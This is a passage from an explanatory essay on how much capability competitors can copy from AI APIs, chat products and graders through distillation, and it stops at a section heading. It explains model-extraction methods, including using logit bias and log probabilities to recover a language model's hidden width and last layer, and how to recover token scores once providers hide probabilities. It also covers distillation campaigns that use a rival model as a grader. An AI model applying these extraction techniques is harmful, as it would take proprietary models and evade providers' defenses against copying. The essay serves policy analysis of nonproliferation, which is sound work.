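# How much AI capability competitors can copy from APIs, chat, agents and finished products

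## What a competitor can learn from the output of an AI system

Companies that build large AI models usually keep the models on their own servers and sell what the models produce. Some sell raw access through an API (application programming interface), which lets other programs send requests to the model. Others sell a chat assistant, an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, or only a finished result such as a drug candidate or a piece of software. A competitor can buy any of these and train a rival model on the output. This practice drew wide attention in 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting millions of exchanges with its Claude models. How much a competitor gains depends a good deal on the form of the product, so developers might be able to limit the spread of a capability by choosing what form of output to sell, and to whom (nonproliferation by product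 design).

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of them, often around 100,000 long. Given the text so far, the model computes a score $z_i$ for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

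The temperature $T$ is a setting, normally 1. A higher value flattens the distribution, which makes unlikely tokens more probable. The software then picks one token, usually by a random draw from these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again to get the next one. Customers mostly see only the chosen tokens, but some APIs also return a few of the 100,000 probabilities the model computes at each step.

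### Distillation

Training one model on the outputs of another began as a way to save computation. Averaging the predictions of many models gives better answers than using a single model, but running all of them for every user takes too much computation. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained one small model to reproduce the probabilities that a larger system assigned, and called this distillation. Today, the model that supplies the outputs is usually called the "teacher" and the model that trains on them the "student".

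Hinton and colleagues used the teacher's probabilities instead of just the right answers because the probabilities it gives to wrong answers are also informative. An image classifier shown a BMW gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two reflects how the classifier groups things. Probabilities that small have almost no influence on training, so they raised the temperature to make them large enough to matter.

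"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested the method on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's softened probabilities. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit of distillation, because the network that made 146 errors had none of the usual protections against overfitting. In another experiment, the small network's training examples contained no 3s. After a single number was adjusted to correct its bias against answering "3", it recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network assigned to other digits.

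In the same paper, Hinton and colleagues also proposed thinking of a network's knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. People tend to identify that knowledge with the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. On the paper's view, someone who buys access to a model and sees enough of its inputs and outputs is looking at the knowledge itself, however well the seller guards the parameters.

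Most distillation of language models now uses only the teacher's text. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, calls this an abuse of the original term. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert prefers "synthetic data" in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* However, *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) explains that training on a teacher's text is the original 2015 method with one sampled token in place of the teacher's full probability distribution at each step. Over many samples, training moves the student toward the same target, but with more noise.

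### Fine-tuning on a teacher's text, and reinforcement learning

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the public internet. They then refine it, mostly by two methods.

In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects example answers and trains the model to reproduce them. Each training step adjusts the parameters to make each token of an example more probable given the tokens before it. If another model, called the teacher, wrote the examples, this is distillation. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a problem, a person or a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

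*On-Policy Distillation*, published by Thinking Machines, a company that sells tools for training models, uses chess to explain the difference between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on a teacher model's text. Reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach, because you find out whether you won but not which move lost the game. Fine-tuning is like watching a grandmaster, whose moves are all strong but are played from positions a beginner seldom reaches. A student model trained only on the teacher's text can make an early mistake that the teacher never makes, then drift further from anything it saw in training.

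A common version of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same question. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) describes how learning stalls if all of them fail, because no attempt is better than the others. A student that cannot solve any of the problems therefore needs another way to start, and a stronger model's worked answers are an obvious one. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert describes this as the main current use of distillation, with roughly a million prompts and good answers used to seed a new skill before a long stretch of filtering and reinforcement learning.

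A third method, on-policy distillation, combines the two. The student writes its own attempt and the teacher scores every token. Thinking Machines cites figures from Alibaba's Qwen team in which a student scored 55.0% on a set of competition math problems after fine-tuning on teacher text. Further training with reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation from the same starting point raised it to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. The method requires the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote. Qwen had these because it owned both models, but an outsider who can buy only text does not have them.

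Competitors can also use a strong model to clean errors out of training data and to grade a student model's attempts during reinforcement learning. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, lists both uses alongside generating synthetic data and extracting reasoning.

### Imitable signal

Suppose a student scores 60% on some test after training on a product's output. That is hard to interpret until we know what the same competitor could have managed otherwise. If it would have reached 55% with free materials, the product contributed five points. Imitable signal is the part of a sold output that makes a competitor's training run do better than it would have done without it:

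$$\text{imitable signal} = \text{score with the output} - \text{score with the best substitute}$$

The best substitute for a closed model is often an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put their average lag behind the best closed models at four months in May 2026, and at six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores, and placed the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on December 3. A closed model's output is therefore most useful to a competitor for capabilities that no open-weight model has yet. The strongest model may not be the best teacher, meaning the model whose output is used to train another. Lambert reports that open projects have struggled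 to improve their training recipes by switching to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better.

Using open-weight models as the baseline is complicated because some of their developers have been accused of training on the outputs of closed models. Once they publish the resulting model, everyone else can distill from it. If an AI system's output adds little to that baseline today, the reason may be that someone already copied the system's predecessor.

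Nobody outside the companies can directly measure how much copied data helps a competitor build a frontier model. That would take two training runs, identical except that only one used the copied data, and CNAS points out that outsiders lack the competitor's base model, its data and the hundreds of millions of dollars needed. Informed observers disagree about the size of the effect. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a developer get close to broad frontier capability with several times less computation, though probably not ten times less. Beren Millidge, in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), thinks the effect is oversold. He sees distillation as a good and fairly cheap start for reasoning, but thinks losing it would not greatly hamper Chinese labs. CNAS replies in effect that well-run firms would not go to such trouble for nothing. Their effort is decent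 evidence that they expect a gain, but weak evidence of its size.

### Five things that decide how much a product leaks

*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) describes a would-be copier by three things: how many queries it can make, how many distinct prompts it has, and what the interface accepts and returns. These criteria assume an API, so comparing an API with a molecule in a patent filing requires a slightly different set: how much each output contains, how much of the process it shows, whether the buyer chooses the questions, how many outputs the buyer can collect, and whether the buyer can check that they are right.

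The amount in each output ranges from a single grade, through text, to the full probabilities behind every token.

Two outputs can give the same answer, but a competitor can learn much more from one that also shows its reasoning. *The Distillation Game* (2026) fine-tuned a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B, on grade-school math problems. The model scored 0.76% before fine-tuning, 3.43% after training on questions with bare answers, and between 52% and 55% after training on worked reasoning from commercial Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models. On a harder set of problems, the advantage was much smaller, with scores of 11% after training on bare answers and 12% to 16% after training on reasoning. The starting score below 1% also suggests that the original model failed partly because it didn't give answers in the expected form, which almost any worked examples would fix. The fifty-point gain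 is also measured against bare answers rather than reasoning from a free open-weight model, so it overstates, by an unknown amount, what a competitor can learn from the commercial models' reasoning.

A buyer who writes the prompts can choose which skills to copy. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) notes that a distiller can concentrate its whole query budget on one valuable skill. Good prompts are scarce, however, and Lambert says that getting them is now often the hardest part. When a company sells only finished results, it chooses the prompts, and the buyer gets only what those prompts cover.

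Training on more of a model's answers has diminishing returns. In experiments by Thinking Machines, a student model reached 60% on the competition problems after fine-tuning on an open-weight teacher's answers to 400,000 prompts, and the trend implied that reaching 70% would take about 2 million. A seller who hopes to protect a capability by limiting volume would therefore need to set the limit low enough to restrict competitors early on, when additional answers improve the student most.

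Output is more useful to a competitor that can check it. A competitor that can run a program's tests, or compare a math answer with a known solution, can discard the teacher model's mistakes and ask again. With a drug candidate, it may wait years to find out whether the drug works. But a competitor that can score answers automatically can also train its own model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, provided the model sometimes succeeds. The teacher's output then saves time and computation, but the competitor might have reached the same capability without it.

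### Counting bits, and why the count misleads

The amount in an output has a natural unit. A choice among $N$ equally likely options carries $\log_2 N$ bits, and no choice among $N$ options can carry more on average. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the ceilings are these:

| What the buyer receives | The most it can carry |
|---|---|
| A pass/fail verdict | 1 bit |
| A grade from 1 to 10 | 3.3 bits |
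| One token of text | 16.6 bits |
| An answer of 1,000 tokens | 16,600 bits |
| The full probabilities behind one token | 100,000 numbers |

A token can therefore carry as much information as five grades. At 16 bits per number, the probability vector for a single position in the text is 1.6 million bits, nearly a hundred times the most the whole 1,000-token answer can carry.

Real outputs carry much less information than these maximums. Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), estimates that a token provides about 11 bits to a model that knows how common each token is, and about 3 bits to a well-trained model, which can mostly guess what comes next. A verdict carries a full bit only when the student succeeds half the time. At a success rate of one in ten, it carries 0.47 bits, which is very little feedback for the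 computation used if the attempt ran to 10,000 tokens.

The amount of information in a text, counted in bits, does not determine its value for training. A file of randomly generated passwords contains a lot of information in the technical sense, because no one can predict the next character, but a model that trains on it learns nothing it can use elsewhere. The same is true of a photograph with its pixels shuffled. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract. By that measure, the value of a text depends on who is learning from it, since an encrypted proof, for example, is noise to anyone without the key.

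Training on more of a teacher's feedback can make a student model worse. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) had a teacher score each token of a much smaller student's work, then trained the student on only some of the scores. Training on a random 80% of them produced 38.4% accuracy, compared with 30.2% for all of them. The student's limited capacity may explain part of that, but when the teacher and student were the same size, 10% of the scores still did nearly as well as the full set. A grade that carries only 3.3 bits can also be valuable, because it evaluates the student's own attempt, which the grandmaster's games do not. Bit counts are still useful for setting an upper limit on what a competitor can learn from grades, since a thousand of them cannot carry more than 3,300 bits.

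### Capabilities, results, parameters and ideas

Copying a capability means producing a model that can handle new cases. A firm that reproduces a competitor's molecule can make that molecule but is no better at designing the next one. The firm can gain capability from a competitor's results only if it gathers enough of them to train a model on.

A competitor can also copy a capability without copying the whole model. In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski and colleagues (2019) distinguish three goals: doing the task as well as the original, giving the same answers (including mistakes), and matching it on every possible input. They achieved the third only for small two-layer networks. People who distill language models mostly want the first, and their student models remain recognizably different from the originals. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability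 for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) found that distillation made a student's responses harder to tell apart from its teacher's, but still possible to tell apart.

Someone who steals a model's parameters gets all of its skills, including those no one thought to ask about. Stealing them requires a break-in or an insider, and companies spend heavily on preventing both. Distillation avoids those defenses because it uses only the outputs the company sells, but it transfers only the skills that the competitor's questions elicit. The copy may therefore lack the original's safety training. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, centers its case on this concern.

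Finally, a competitor can learn just that something is possible. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in 2024, several other labs produced their own within months. A small academic team came fairly close to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months, although the team also had a rough public description of the design. A company can't prevent this by choosing which kind of product to sell, because competitors can learn that something is possible from an announcement alone.

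## Raw API access: token probabilities and automated grading

Through an API, a customer can adjust settings that a chat window hides and, on some services, receive token probabilities along with the text. A competitor can use those probabilities to calculate some of the model's parameters without any training. It can also have the model grade a student model's answers and use the grades, each only a few characters long, as training data.

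### Solving for the parameters of a small model

In the mid-2010s, Amazon, BigML and other companies began offering prediction services. A customer uploaded data, the service trained a small model on it, and users then paid for each prediction. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed that a user could often copy such a model exactly. A common type was logistic regression, which takes a list of $d$ numbers $x$ describing a case, such as a borrower's age and income, and returns a probability:

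$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

The $d$ weights in $w$ and the constant $b$ are the whole model. The services returned $p$ to many decimal places, so an attacker could undo the curve:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and knows $p$, so each query gives one linear equation, and $d+1$ queries are enough to find all $d+1$ unknowns. With two inputs, querying $(0,0)$ gives $b$, $(1,0)$ gives $w_1+b$, and $(0,1)$ gives $w_2+b$.

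Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit-recognition model on Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a larger model with 1,485 queries. BigML offered decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions. Trees have no equation to solve, but the confidence value roughly identified the branch a case had ended up on, so the attackers could map the branches by varying the inputs. They copied two trees, and the larger took 4,013 queries, which would have cost between about 40 cents and $20 at BigML's prices. All four copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. The services were real, but Tramèr and colleagues had trained the target models themselves, in their own accounts.

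They also tested the obvious defense of returning only the predicted label. Their attacks still produced copies that matched the original more than 99% of the time for several types of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

### Why a language model's outputs reveal its width

Nobody can solve for a whole language model this way. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) list three obstacles: language models take tokens as input instead of freely adjustable numbers, contain components that the known methods can't handle, and are orders of magnitude larger than any model previously extracted. They targeted only the last layer, which is much simpler than the rest.

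At each step, the network condenses the text so far into a list of $h$ numbers, called the hidden state. The number $h$ is the model's width, usually a few thousand. The last layer is a table $W$ with one row of $h$ numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying the table by the hidden state $g$ gives the scores $z$ that the softmax turns into probabilities:

$$z = Wg$$

A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore produces 100,000 scores from only a few thousand numbers. The scores can't all vary independently, and the number that can reveals $h$.

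A toy model with a vocabulary of 5 and a width of 2 makes this concrete. Suppose its last layer is

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\\-1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

and that three prompts lead to the hidden states $(1,2)$, $(3,1)$ and $(-1,3)$. The model's scores for the five tokens are then:

| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
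| B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 3 | 2 | −5 | 10 |

From this table alone, a customer can see that row C is twice row A minus row B. The row from any further prompt will also be a combination of rows A and B, because each hidden state has only two numbers. The table's rank stays at 2 however many rows the customer adds, so the width is 2.

On a real model, rounding errors keep the rows from matching perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore compute the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and look for the point where these values drop sharply to almost zero. For Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model with a width of 2,048, the drop appears once the attacker has slightly more than 2,048 rows. The method came within one of the true width for five of six open-weight models. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it gave 757 instead of 768, and inspection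 showed that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions.

### From the width to the last layer

The same table contains the last layer, in a disguised form. Writing the toy model's scores for prompts A and B as two columns gives

$$\tilde W=\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\\3&4\\0&5\\5&0\end{pmatrix}=W\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

which is the real layer multiplied by an unknown 2-by-2 matrix. The customer can't remove that matrix. A network with layer $W$ and hidden state $(-1,3)$ gives exactly the same scores as one with layer $\tilde W$ and hidden state $(2,-1)$, so the scores don't show which of the two is running. This is what Carlini and colleagues mean by recovering the layer "up to symmetries".

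An attacker also has to get the scores, and no commercial API simply returns them. In early 2024, OpenAI's returned the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens. It also offered a setting called logit bias, which adds a number of the customer's choice to the scores of selected tokens before the softmax. Developers use it to block words or steer the output. Carlini and colleagues used a large bias $B$ to push four tokens at a time into the top five, next to the token $R$ that would have come first anyway. Every log probability $y$ contains the same unknown normalizing term, which cancels when they subtract one from another:

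$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Each query thus gives four scores relative to $R$, and 25,000 queries give all 100,000. Finding the width takes far fewer queries per prompt, because it requires scores for only slightly more than $h$ tokens.

Carlini and colleagues tested five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI later confirmed that every width they had calculated was exactly right. The researchers extracted the last layer only from ada and babbage, two small older models, and estimated the cost of extracting it from the rest.

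| OpenAI model | Width | Cost to find the width | Cost to extract the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI asked them not to publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, which were still in use. But Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (*Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, 2024) had independently found the same leak and collected nearly 6,000 outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo. There was a drop between the 4,600th and 4,650th singular values of these outputs. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the width was 4,096, since developers usually choose powers of two and any corrupted outputs would push the estimate up.

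### What a competitor gains from it

The last layer is a small part of a large model. Meta's LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 32,000, so its last layer has 262 million parameters, about 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extract the layers below it, because those aren't linear. They also see no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer.

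The layer doesn't provide any capability either, because it only translates hidden states into tokens. The skill is in computing the right hidden state. Finlayson and colleagues similarly say that knowing the width doesn't help a competitor improve its own model, but the width does suggest the model's size. Most known models with a width of 4,096 have around 7 billion parameters, so the researchers thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably used about that many for each token. A competitor could use such a figure to estimate what the model costs to run.

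The attack is more directly relevant to distillation because it reduces the number of API calls needed to collect complete probability distributions. In the toy model, the score of token 3 is always the sum of the scores of tokens 1 and 2, and similar rules give the scores of tokens 4 and 5. Someone who has worked out these rules can measure just two scores per prompt and calculate the other three. For a model like gpt-3.5-turbo, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the API calls needed for one full distribution from 20,000 or more to about 800.

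That is still a lot of calls for one token. Their cost estimates imply about $5 per million calls, so full distributions for a 1,000-token answer would cost around $4. For 400,000 answers, the number of prompts in the Thinking Machines fine-tuning experiment, the cost would be $1.6 million. It would be higher in practice because each call has to include the text so far. A competitor would do better using the few probabilities that an API returns with each token at no extra charge, which probably cover most of the distribution.

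OpenAI had already removed a feature that would be more useful to a competitor today. Until 2023, customers could combine two settings, called echo and logprobs, to get the model's probabilities for text they supplied. On-policy distillation needs these probabilities to score the student's attempts. With an API that returns probabilities only for text the model generates, a customer would have to resubmit the student's attempt with one more token each time, and the API would have to accept a half-finished answer.

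### How providers responded

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after Carlini and colleagues warned them. The simplest fix is to remove logit bias, but this would hurt customers who use it for legitimate purposes. Providers could instead refuse requests that combine logit bias with token probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. They could also add noise or pad the last layer with fake dimensions. Carlini and colleagues used padding to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide instead of 768.

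An attacker can still recover a model's token scores if an API hides the probabilities but keeps logit bias. The attacker raises a token's bias until the model picks that token, and the bias required is the gap between its score and the top score. The best version of this method in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when the API also returned five probabilities. OpenAI's API still allowed a similar method in 2025. According to *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), a paper on recovering hidden prompts, the API offered both logit bias and the probability of the most likely token, which together let a customer find any other token's probability with a short search.

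Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers should not close this leak. The set of outputs a model can produce works as a signature, so customers could use it to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model or is reselling an open-weight model against its license. The signature would be less useful for catching distillation, because a student model has its own last layer, and so its own signature, even if it learned everything from another model's answers.

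### Which APIs return probabilities in late 2026

The strongest closed models have mostly stopped returning token probabilities, although the evidence is partly from developers' posts on support forums.

At OpenAI, access to token probabilities depends on whether the customer can turn the model's reasoning off. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, developers tested GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.4 with reasoning off and got the probability of each chosen token, but requests for alternative tokens often failed with a server error. Requests to other models in the GPT-5 series returned a message that reasoning models don't support the feature. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists reasoning settings from "low" to "max", with no way to switch reasoning off, and LiteLLM, whose software connects developers to many models, confirms that Astra rejects "none". The reseller CometAPI's overview,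 *GPT-6 Astra 一覽*, says OpenAI advises developers to remove the parameter that requests alternative tokens. Some older models do return alternatives. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a developer posted a working request for the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4.1 nano.

Google added token probabilities to its Gemini API, then withdrew them for Gemini 3 models. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini models on Google's cloud platform would return the probabilities of the chosen token and its top alternatives. Developers later complained in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that the feature had stopped working overnight in preview versions of Gemini 3 and 3.1. When a developer then asked on the same forum whether this was a bug (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro,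 3.6 Flash)*), the reply was that it was intended and applied to all "3.X models".

Anthropic's API is the most closed of the three. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility* page, which covers an interface that accepts requests written for OpenAI's models, lists token probabilities and logit bias as "ignored". Newer Claude models also reject any temperature below 1, and the interface caps higher values at 1, so attackers can't vary the temperature, which Carlini and colleagues thought might help them infer scores.

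None of these pages gives distillation as the reason, and providers may have other reasons. For example, reasoning models write a long hidden text before they answer, so the probabilities of the visible tokens are a weaker measure of the model's confidence.

A customer can always estimate probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the replies, but measuring a 1% chance to within about a tenth of a percentage point takes roughly 10,000 requests for one token at one position. A competitor that wants full distributions can instead run an open-weight model on its own computers and read every probability directly.

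### Buying grades instead of answers

Providers can hide token probabilities and reasoning, but any model that replies in text can give a grade. The buyer sends a question, an answer and some criteria, and asks for a number. This also works in a chat window, but training takes many thousands of grades, which are only convenient to request with a program.

Grading is also fairly cheap, because the model reads much more than it writes and input tokens cost less than output tokens. LiteLLM lists GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Astra's hidden reasoning before each grade adds to the cost and can't be turned off.

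### UltraFeedback: a million ratings from GPT-4

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, to grade about 256,000 answers. Cui and colleagues gathered 63,967 instructions from public datasets and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from small open-weight models to GPT-4 itself. GPT-4 rated every answer from 1 to 5 on how well it followed the instruction and on its truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also wrote a critique of each answer. To keep the ratings consistent, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 a written description of each score, showed it all four answers together and asked it to explain its ratings. This produced over a million pieces of feedback.

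They then trained a reward model, UltraRM, to predict which answers deserve high ratings. UltraRM was a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, and its training data also included some public collections of human preferences. A chat model called UltraLM-13B wrote 512 answers in each of 80 rounds of reinforcement learning, and UltraRM scored all 40,960 at no further charge from OpenAI. A company monitoring its API for suspicious grading would have seen only the grading done before UltraRM was trained.

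UltraLM's average win rate on three sets of chat questions rose from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its opponents were older OpenAI models, gpt-3.5-turbo on two sets and text-davinci-003 on the third. Even without further training, UltraLM's win rate on the third set rose from 76.5% to 91.5% when it wrote 16 answers to each question and UltraRM picked the best.

GPT-4 also judged these comparisons, which is a problem because the training had rewarded answers that GPT-4 rates highly. Cui and colleagues had people judge a sample of 266 comparisons, and the trained model's average win rate was similar, at 64.3% according to people and 67.3% according to GPT-4. However, the two differed widely on individual sets of questions, and in both directions. On one set, people preferred the trained model 46% of the time and GPT-4 61%, while on another, people gave it a higher win rate than GPT-4 did.

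UltraLM's average score on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose only from 63.3 to 64.3. Training on the ratings mostly made its answers more like those that people and GPT-4 prefer, and added little to its knowledge or reasoning. It still trailed gpt-3.5-turbo in math and code, which Cui and colleagues attribute to limits of the original model and a lack of relevant questions in the dataset.

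### Zephyr: a small model trained on the ratings

In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used the same ratings to train a chat model without new human labeling. They started from Mistral-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on about 200,000 dialogues written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo. They then used the UltraFeedback ratings to form pairs of answers. For each instruction, the highest-rated answer became the preferred one, $y_w$, and one of the other three, chosen at random, became the rejected one, $y_l$.

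They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that skips the reward model. It adjusts the student to increase

$$\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_0(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_0(y_l|x)}\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the student gives an answer to prompt $x$, $\pi_0$ is the probability it gave before this stage, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression, and $\beta$ is a setting that controls how far the student may move. The student does well by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, compared with where it started. Each training run typically took two to four hours on 16 Nvidia A100 processors.

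Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-part chat questions that GPT-4 grades. Meta's Llama2-Chat-70B, which is ten times as large and had learned from a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86, while GPT-3.5-turbo scored 7.94 and GPT-4 8.99. To find out what the ratings contributed, Tunstall and colleagues compared several shorter training runs:

| Training given to Mistral-7B | MT-Bench score |
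|---|---|
| Rated pairs only | 4.76 |
| GPT-3.5 dialogues only | 6.64 |
| GPT-3.5 dialogues, then copying the top-rated answers | 6.19 |
| GPT-3.5 dialogues, then rated pairs | 7.00 |

Both students in the last two rows saw the top-rated answers, some of which came from GPT-4 and other strong models. Copying those answers made one student slightly worse, but training the other to prefer them over the alternatives made it better, so the gain came at least partly from the ratings. The first row shows that ratings are no use to a model that hasn't yet learned to hold a conversation. That student kept printing the markers that separate speakers' turns.

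Zephyr needed very little information from its grader, GPT-4. For each instruction, the training used only GPT-4's judgment of which of four answers was best, which is at most 2 bits. Over 64,000 instructions, that comes to at most 128,000 bits, or 16 kilobytes. The answers contain far more information, but a competitor could have gotten similar ones from open-weight models.

The gain was again mostly in conversation, and Zephyr remained much weaker than the commercial models in math and coding. Its scores may also be too high, because GPT-4 is known to favor models distilled from it. Tunstall and colleagues call this bias the main limitation of their study.

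### DeepSeek's use of Claude as a grader

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is evidence that a leading developer has used a rival's model to grade answers. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, one of the three Chinese developers it accused that February, had sent Claude grading tasks based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. Claude was in effect the reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. Anthropic says it used request metadata to trace the accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek, but it didn't publish the underlying data. It has a commercial interest in the subject, and also a political one, since the same post argues for export controls on chips.

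Anthropic doesn't say how many of DeepSeek's roughly 150,000 exchanges were for grading, or how much they helped. The total is far smaller than the millions Anthropic attributes to the other two developers, but even a modest number of grading exchanges could have been useful. UltraFeedback covered only 64,000 instructions, and a competitor that trains its own reward model on the first batch of grades doesn't need to keep buying more.

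It is hard to change the product so that competitors can't use it for automated grading. A provider can withdraw token probabilities and lose little, because most customers never ask for them. But many customers ask models to evaluate text, including teachers who mark essays and companies that test their own chatbots, and a single request from a competitor looks much like theirs. Anthropic says the sign of a copying campaign is thousands of similar prompts arriving from coordinated accounts.

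How much a competitor would lose without the best grader depends on the next best one it could use. Neither *UltraFeedback* nor *Zephyr* measures this loss, because neither trained the same student on a weaker model's ratings. The closest comparison is between reward models. A version of UltraRM trained only on GPT-4's ratings predicted human preferences with 66.8% accuracy on average, while the best open alternative with a full set of results reached 60.1%. That gap reflects the size of the dataset and of the reward model as well as the quality of the grader, and open-weight models now grade much better than they did in 2023. A rival's model is most useful as a grader for work that no program can check, such as essays, advice or research plans.

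## Chat answers: the imitation models of 2023

A chat assistant gives a competitor text without token probabilities. In the spring of 2023, several university groups trained small models on such text from OpenAI's models and reported that copies costing a few hundred dollars came close to the originals. In May, researchers at UC Berkeley found that such copies had learned ChatGPT's writing style but little of its ability.

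### Alpaca and Vicuna

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) set out to make a good assistant on an academic budget. They started from LLaMA, a capable base model that Meta had just released. To get training data, they showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 examples from a set of 175 human-written instructions and answers and asked it for more. This gave them 52,000 different instructions with answers for less than $500, or about a cent each. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost less than $100. They bought the answers through OpenAI's API but used only the text, which a chat window would also have shown them.

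Five of the student authors then compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 on everyday tasks, such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. The result surprised Taori and colleagues, who warned that their test might be too small and narrow. They also noticed that Alpaca often made things up. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. They restricted Alpaca to academic research, partly because OpenAI's terms forbade customers to develop competing models with its output.

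Two weeks later, LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) described a copy of ChatGPT made without buying any answers. LMSYS, a group of researchers from several universities, collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their chats with ChatGPT. The group fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on these for a day on eight A100s, which cost around $300. The conversations had several turns and longer answers than Alpaca's training data, so Vicuna's answers were more detailed than Alpaca's.

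LMSYS announced that Vicuna had "90%* ChatGPT quality", with the asterisk pointing to a note that called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". GPT-4 had scored each answer to 80 questions out of 10, and Vicuna's total was 638 to ChatGPT's 693, or 92%. In another comparison on the same questions, GPT-4 gave LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, 513 of the 800 possible points (64%), so Vicuna's score was weaker evidence that it was close to ChatGPT than it seemed. LMSYS also said that GPT-4 was a poor judge of math and code, and that Vicuna was weak at math and reasoning.

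These caveats got less attention than the price. In a LessWrong discussion, *alpaca a strong open source instruction following model*, one commenter quoted the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying people hadn't realized "what a big deal" Stanford's cheap retraining was. Many people in the industry began to think companies with closed models would soon have no advantage.

### Testing the claims

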